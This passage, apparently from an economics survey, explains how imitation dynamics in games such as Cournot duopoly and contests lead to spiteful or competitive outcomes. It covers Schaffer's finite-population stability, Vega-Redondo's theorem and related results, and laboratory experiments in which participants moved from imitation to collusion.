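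With several sinks, the mismatch could affect which outcome to expect. In the three-player game, finite populations with rare mutations and strong selection can move from one sink to the other only if a harmful mutant takes over. If the sink that contains (0, 0, 0) is much harder to leave than the other, it can have almost all the long-run weight. In large populations where several strategies are present at once, small fluctuations can carry play from that sink to the other without such a takeover. This still takes luck, since most paths that start near (0, 0, 0) end with only one population having switched. But the only attractor is certain to contain just the sink with (1, 1, 1), so the two limits could favour different outcomes.

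Even when the sink and the attractor match, they can imply different frequencies for the profiles. In the original version of Shapley's game, imitators with rare mutations and strong selection spend a sixth of their time at each profile of the cycle if all mutations are equally likely. The replicator dynamic follows the same cycle, but the share of time spent at each profile never settles. Each stay at a profile is about 2.55 times as long as the last, so by the end of a stay the populations have spent about 61% of the total time so far at that profile.

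## When people imitate their direct competitors

In the models that lead to sink equilibria, people copy members of their own population, whom they never play against. For example, men copy other men, but their payoffs depend on what women do. Firms in the same market, however, copy rivals whose profits they also affect.

Suppose all members of a group play s and earn the same, and then one of them switches to s′. Imitators compare the deviator with the others, so what matters to them is the deviator's lead:

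lead = change in the deviator's payoff − change in the others' payoff.

With one population per role, a lone mutant has no effect on its colleagues, so the second term is zero and the mutant's lead equals its own gain. Imitators therefore adopt better replies. Among direct competitors, the second term can be large, so a mutation that hurts the mutant can still spread if it hurts the rivals more.

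### A market with two firms

In a Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 3 per unit, and the price is 15 minus total output. With three possible outputs, the profits are:

| | Firm 2: 3 | Firm 2: 4 | Firm 2: 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: 3 | 18, 18 | 15, 20 | 9, 18 |
| Firm 1: 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 | 8, 12 |
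| Firm 1: 6 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 | 0, 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium both firms produce 4. If both produce 6, the price falls to 3, which is the cost of producing one more unit. Economists call this the competitive or Walrasian outcome, because firms reach it if they ignore their own effect on the price.

If firm 1 raises its output from 4 to 6 while firm 2 stays at 4, firm 1's profit falls from 16 to 12, but firm 2's falls further, from 16 to 8. Firm 1 now earns more than firm 2, so firm 2 copies it, and both firms' profits fall to zero.

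The competitive outcome passes the same test. A firm that cuts its output from 6 to 3 raises its own profit from 0 to 9, but its rival now earns 18, so the first firm imitates its rival and goes back to 6. A firm that raises its output to 7 also goes back, because the price falls to 2 and it loses 7 while its rival loses only 6.

Now suppose there are many such markets, and each firm copies only firms that hold the same role in other markets. If everyone produces 4 and one firm tries 6, it earns 12 while its counterparts earn 16, so none of them copy it. Better replies lead from every cell of the table to (4, 4), which is the only sink equilibrium. The long-run output is therefore 4 if firms copy their counterparts in other markets and 6 if they copy their competitors.

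### Schaffer's definition

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, adapted evolutionary stability to small groups. If all members of a group play the same game together, a strategy s is a finite-population evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other strategy s′,

π(s | s′, s, …, s) ≥ π(s′ | s, …, s).

Here π is a player's payoff, with the player's own strategy before the bar and the others' strategies after it. The condition means that a lone deviator must not earn more than the players who still play s. A Nash equilibrium requires instead that π(s | s, …, s) ≥ π(s′ | s, …, s), which compares the deviator's payoff with what it earned before deviating. An ESS is therefore a Nash equilibrium of a different game, in which players care only about how much more they earn than the others.

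Schaffer describes such players as "spiteful", since they act partly to lower their competitors' payoffs, and shows that spite is strongest in small populations. The duopoly gives an example. Let N firms meet in random pairs, copy successful members of the whole population, and choose any output they like. A firm that overproduces now hurts only one of its N − 1 rivals at a time. The ESS output is

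12 / (3 − 1/(N − 1)),

which is 6 for two firms, 4.8 for three and 4.01 for a hundred. In a very large population it approaches the Nash output of 4. The one-population version of α-Rank, in which hawks did so well, in effect always sets N to 2.

The same reasoning undermines a common defence of the assumption that firms maximise profits, Milton Friedman's conjecture that competition eliminates firms that do not. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that this conjecture can fail when firms have market power. A firm that gives up some profit reduces its own chance of survival, but if it reduces its profit-maximising rivals' chances more, it is still more likely to survive than they are.

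### Vega-Redondo's theorem

Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, used this comparison to derive a result about long-run behaviour. In the model, any number of identical firms repeatedly choose outputs. Occasionally each firm copies the output that earned the highest profit in the previous period, and with a small probability μ it picks an output at random. As μ goes to zero, the share of time the process spends at the competitive outcome goes to one.

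The proof uses the fact that all firms sell at the same price. If unit costs are constant, as in the example, a deviator's lead over the others is

(price − unit cost) × (deviator's output − others' output).

When the price is above cost, the largest firm earns the most, and when it is below cost, the smallest firm loses the least. If all firms produce the same output and it isn't the competitive one, a single firm that switches to the competitive output makes a higher profit than the others, and they can then imitate it. At the competitive outcome, a firm that produces more pushes the price below cost and loses more than its competitors, while a firm that produces less pushes the price above cost and earns less than they do. Entering the competitive outcome takes one mutation and leaving it takes at least two, so the time spent elsewhere becomes negligible as μ goes to zero.

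Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proves a more general version using Nöldeke and Samuelson's recurrent sets, which closely resemble sink equilibria. A recurrent set is a minimal collection of absorbing states that single mutations cannot leave. At least one always exists, and only states in recurrent sets can keep weight as μ goes to zero. When players imitate their competitors, the absorbing states are those in which everyone plays the same strategy. In a graph of these states, an arrow runs from one to another whenever a lone deviator would earn at least as much as the others. The long-run states again lie in sinks, but the arrows depend on how the deviator's payoff compares with the others' payoffs instead of with what it earned before deviating.

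In the duopoly, arrows lead from 3 to 4 and 6, and from 4 to 6, and none leads back. Competitor imitation therefore ends at a profile outside the game's sink equilibrium.

### Aggregative games

Cournot games are aggregative games, in which a player's payoff depends only on the player's own strategy and an aggregate of everyone's strategies, such as total output. Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2005), in *The evolutionary stability of perfectly competitive behavior*, study players who behave as if they were too small to affect the aggregate. A strategy s* is aggregate-taking if it maximizes a player's payoff with the aggregate held fixed at the value it has when everyone plays s*. In a Cournot market, the aggregate-taking strategy is the competitive output.

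The result requires submodularity, which means that if a higher strategy is no better than a lower one at some value of the aggregate, it is also no better at any larger value, and if it is strictly worse, it stays strictly worse. A Cournot market satisfies this whenever the price falls with total output, because a lower price makes additional output less attractive.

Under this condition, an aggregate-taking strategy s* that is the only best choice is also globally stable, meaning that however many players deviate to the same other strategy s, those who stay at s* earn more than the deviators. At the original aggregate, s is worse than s*. If s is higher than s*, the deviation raises the aggregate, so by submodularity s is still worse. If s is lower, the deviation lowers the aggregate. If s were then at least as good as s*, submodularity would make it at least as good at the original aggregate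 too, but it is worse there.

Global stability gives both of the mutation counts that the long-run result needs:

- Leaving s* takes at least two mutations, because a lone deviator earns less than the others.
- Reaching s* from any other uniform state takes one. If all but one player use another strategy, the one who plays s* earns more than they do.

Ordinary evolutionary stability is not enough because of the second count. It covers only a single deviation from s*, but a lone s*-player among people who play something else is in the same position as someone who stayed at s* while everyone else deviated.

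Schipper's examples include shared fisheries and similar resources, bargaining games in which large demands may fail, and contests for a prize. Suppose two people bid for a prize of 100, with chances of winning proportional to the square roots of their bids, and both pay what they bid. In the Nash equilibrium, each bids 12.5 and earns 37.5 on average. If one bids 25 instead, that bidder's average payoff falls to 33.6, but the other's falls further, to 28.9. Imitators end up bidding 25 each and earning 25 on average.

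### Firms with different costs

Firms with different costs can form separate populations and still compete in the same market. In *Long run equilibria in an asymmetric oligopoly*, Tanaka (1999) considers an industry with low-cost and high-cost firms, at least three of each, where each firm copies only firms with the same costs. If marginal costs rise with output, the long-run outcome is again competitive in both groups, up to a small error that disappears as the possible outputs become more finely spaced.

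Suppose there are three low-cost firms and three high-cost firms, and the price is 110 minus total output. Marginal cost at output q is q for a low-cost firm and 2q for a high-cost firm. In the competitive outcome, each low-cost firm produces 20, each high-cost firm produces 10, and the price is 20. In the Nash equilibrium, the price is about 31.

The proof changes one group's output at a time. Given the other group's output, one mutation is enough to bring a group to the output where its marginal cost equals the price. If the high-cost firms start at 14, the low-cost firms move to 17, the high-cost firms then move to 11.8, and so on. In this example, each round cuts the distance to the competitive outcome by 55%. On a coarse grid of outputs, the sequence may stop slightly short of that outcome, so the exact result needs a fine grid.

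Having several populations therefore leads imitators to better replies only if members of the same population don't affect each other's payoffs. Tanaka's model doesn't meet this condition, because firms in the same population affect each other's profits.

Leininger and Moghadam (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability in Asymmetric Oligopoly*, object that Tanaka treats the evolution of each group in isolation. They use the device behind Selten's theorem on strict equilibria, in which roles are assigned by chance and a strategy specifies an output for each role. A mutant can then change both outputs at once, and it competes with all firms in both roles. The price in their solution equals the average of the two marginal costs, weighted by the groups' shares of all firms. In the example, low-cost firms produce 17.6, high-cost firms produce 12.1, and the price is 20.9. The last unit costs a high-cost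 firm 24.2, which is more than the price, but the firm still makes a profit overall. Tanaka's model fits firms whose costs are permanent, while Leininger and Moghadam's fits firms that copy whole plans before they know their costs.

The competitive result is more fragile when firms copy each other without allowing for differences in their costs. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2008) proves that if one firm has even slightly lower fixed costs, every state in which all firms produce the same output has positive long-run probability, provided the output grid is fine enough. Suppose three firms produce at no cost, the price is 120 minus total output, and one firm gets a bonus of 50 per period. At the competitive output of 40 each, the price is zero. If the favoured firm cuts its output to 39.5, the price rises to 0.5, and it earns 69.75 including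 the bonus, while the others earn 20 each. They copy its output, although its lead comes entirely from the bonus. More such steps can take each firm's output well below the Nash level of 30.

### What firms remember

In the duopoly, a firm that leaves the Nash equilibrium earns more than its rival but less than it earned the period before, which it would notice if it remembered its past profits. Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2009), in *Robustness of perfectly competitive equilibria to memory in imitative learning*, therefore let firms copy the strategy with the highest payoff in the last several periods. To be copied, a lone deviator must now earn more than its rivals and more than any remembered payoff. It cannot do this from a strict Nash equilibrium, because deviating lowers its own payoff.

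Two simultaneous deviations can still succeed. Suppose both firms produce 4, and then one tries 3 while the other tries 5. The price stays at 7, and they earn 12 and 20. Neither firm remembers earning as much as 20 before, so both copy the output of 5. Another pair of deviations, to 4 and 6, then leads to the competitive outcome in the same way.

Play can also return from 6 each to 4 each. Suppose firms can choose any whole number up to 9 and the price cannot fall below zero. Starting from 6 each, one firm tries 0 while the other tries 9 and earns 27. Both then copy 9, and each loses 27. After they have forgotten the earlier profits, one firm tries an output of 4. It loses 4 while its rival loses 9, so both switch to 4. With memory, the outputs 4, 5 and 6 all survive as μ goes to zero.

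Alós-Ferrer and Ania prove that in submodular aggregative games where everyone's payoff falls as the aggregate rises, all long-run strategies lie between the Nash equilibrium and the aggregate-taking strategy. Under further conditions on the payoffs and the aggregate, the aggregate-taking strategy is always one of the long-run strategies, and under somewhat stronger conditions so is every strategy in between. These results do not depend on the length of memory. Memory thus makes the prediction less precise but does not make the Nash equilibrium the only outcome. The strategy with the highest remembered payoff can also do badly now, as it can when people sample past play in their own role.

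### When the two kinds of success agree

*Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations* (Ania, 2005) identifies symmetric games in which Schaffer's concept and Nash equilibrium coincide. These include constant-sum games, where payoffs always add up to the same total. If everyone plays the same strategy, each player earns the average payoff, and a deviation does not change that average. So a deviator who ends up behind the others has lost by deviating, and one who ends up ahead has gained.

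The two concepts also coincide when every deviation changes the deviator's own payoff more than anyone else's, because the change in the others' payoffs then cannot reverse the sign of the lead.

In a third class, copying the most successful player never lowers the imitator's payoff. Every ESS is then a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not ESSs. One of Ania's examples is a group project whose success depends on the smallest effort anyone makes. Everyone making the same effort is a Nash equilibrium, whatever the level, because a player who works less loses more from the project's lower value than they save in effort. But the others lose the same amount and save no effort, so the player who works less earns more than they do. The only ESS is therefore zero effort.

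Price competition gives a less bleak result. In another of Ania's examples, two firms set prices, buyers go to the cheaper firm, demand is 10 minus the price, and producing q units costs q²/2. Any common price between 2 and about 4.29 is a Nash equilibrium, but only 3.33 is an ESS. The other prices fail in different ways:

- At a price of 4, each firm earns 7.5. One that undercuts slightly, at 3.9, has to serve the whole market and earns only 5.2, but its rival earns nothing.
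- At a price of 2.5, each firm earns 2.3. One that raises its price sells nothing and earns zero, but its rival has to serve everyone and loses 9.4.

Here spite selects one Nash equilibrium from a large set, and that equilibrium is also the competitive outcome.

### Experiments with human firms

In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) varied what participants in a market experiment knew. Some participants imitated successful rivals when they had the necessary information, and others moved towards best replies. Huck and colleagues report in the 1999 version that information about other firms' outputs and profits made markets more competitive, while information about demand and costs made them less competitive.

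Apesteguia and colleagues tested their own result about unequal costs with 45 students in groups of three, who played for 60 periods. The market was the one in the example above, with outputs limited to between 20 and 40. Participants saw everyone's choices and payoffs but did not know how the payoffs came about. In eight of the 15 groups, one participant received the bonus of 50. The results were:

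| | No bonus | One firm gets a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run prediction for imitators | 40 | Every common output above 20 |
| Average output | 34.1 | 34.7 |
| Profit relative to Nash equilibrium, without the bonus | −39.8% | −42.2% |

The most common output was 40 in both treatments. In simulations of imitators who choose randomly 10% or 20% of the time, the bonus raised profits by more than a third, but it did not raise the participants' profits. One explanation Apesteguia and colleagues suggest is that people tried to beat each other instead of copying mechanically, since a fixed bonus does not change which output maximises a player's lead.

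The averages only partly support the competitive prediction, because they are closer to the Nash output of 30 than to the competitive output of 40. But picking outputs at random would also have given an average of about 30, so the concentration at 40 is stronger evidence than the averages.

Participants given much more time stop behaving this way. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, had 72 students play 1,200 periods of four seconds each, in groups of two or three. Again they saw each other's outputs and profits but did not know the payoff function. They changed partners after 400 and 800 periods. The median outputs were:

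| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive output | 6 | 4 |
| Nash output | 3 | 2.67 |
| Periods 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Periods 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| Periods 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Periods 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |

The first 50 periods resembled the earlier experiments, which typically ended at about that point. Outputs then fell past the Nash level. By the last third of the experiment, pairs' outputs were close to 0.1, the lowest output allowed and the one that maximises joint profit.

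Friedman and colleagues estimate how participants adjusted their output from one period to the next. In pairs, the estimated influence of the highest output in the group fell from 0.59 in the first 50 periods to 0.10 in the last 50, while the influence of the other player's output, whether high or low, rose from 0.01 to 0.32. Participants also tended to keep moving in a direction that had raised their profit and to reverse when it had not. These habits support collusion because the other player soon matches any increase in output, which removes the advantage, while a joint reduction raises both players' profits and so continues.

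The participants never learned their best replies, so knowledge of the Nash equilibrium cannot explain why they stopped imitating. Friedman and colleagues think that low profits and awareness that everyone could earn more probably led participants to stop. Vega-Redondo's theorem assumes that firms keep the same rule forever, but in this experiment most of the change came within the first few hundred periods, or less than half an hour.
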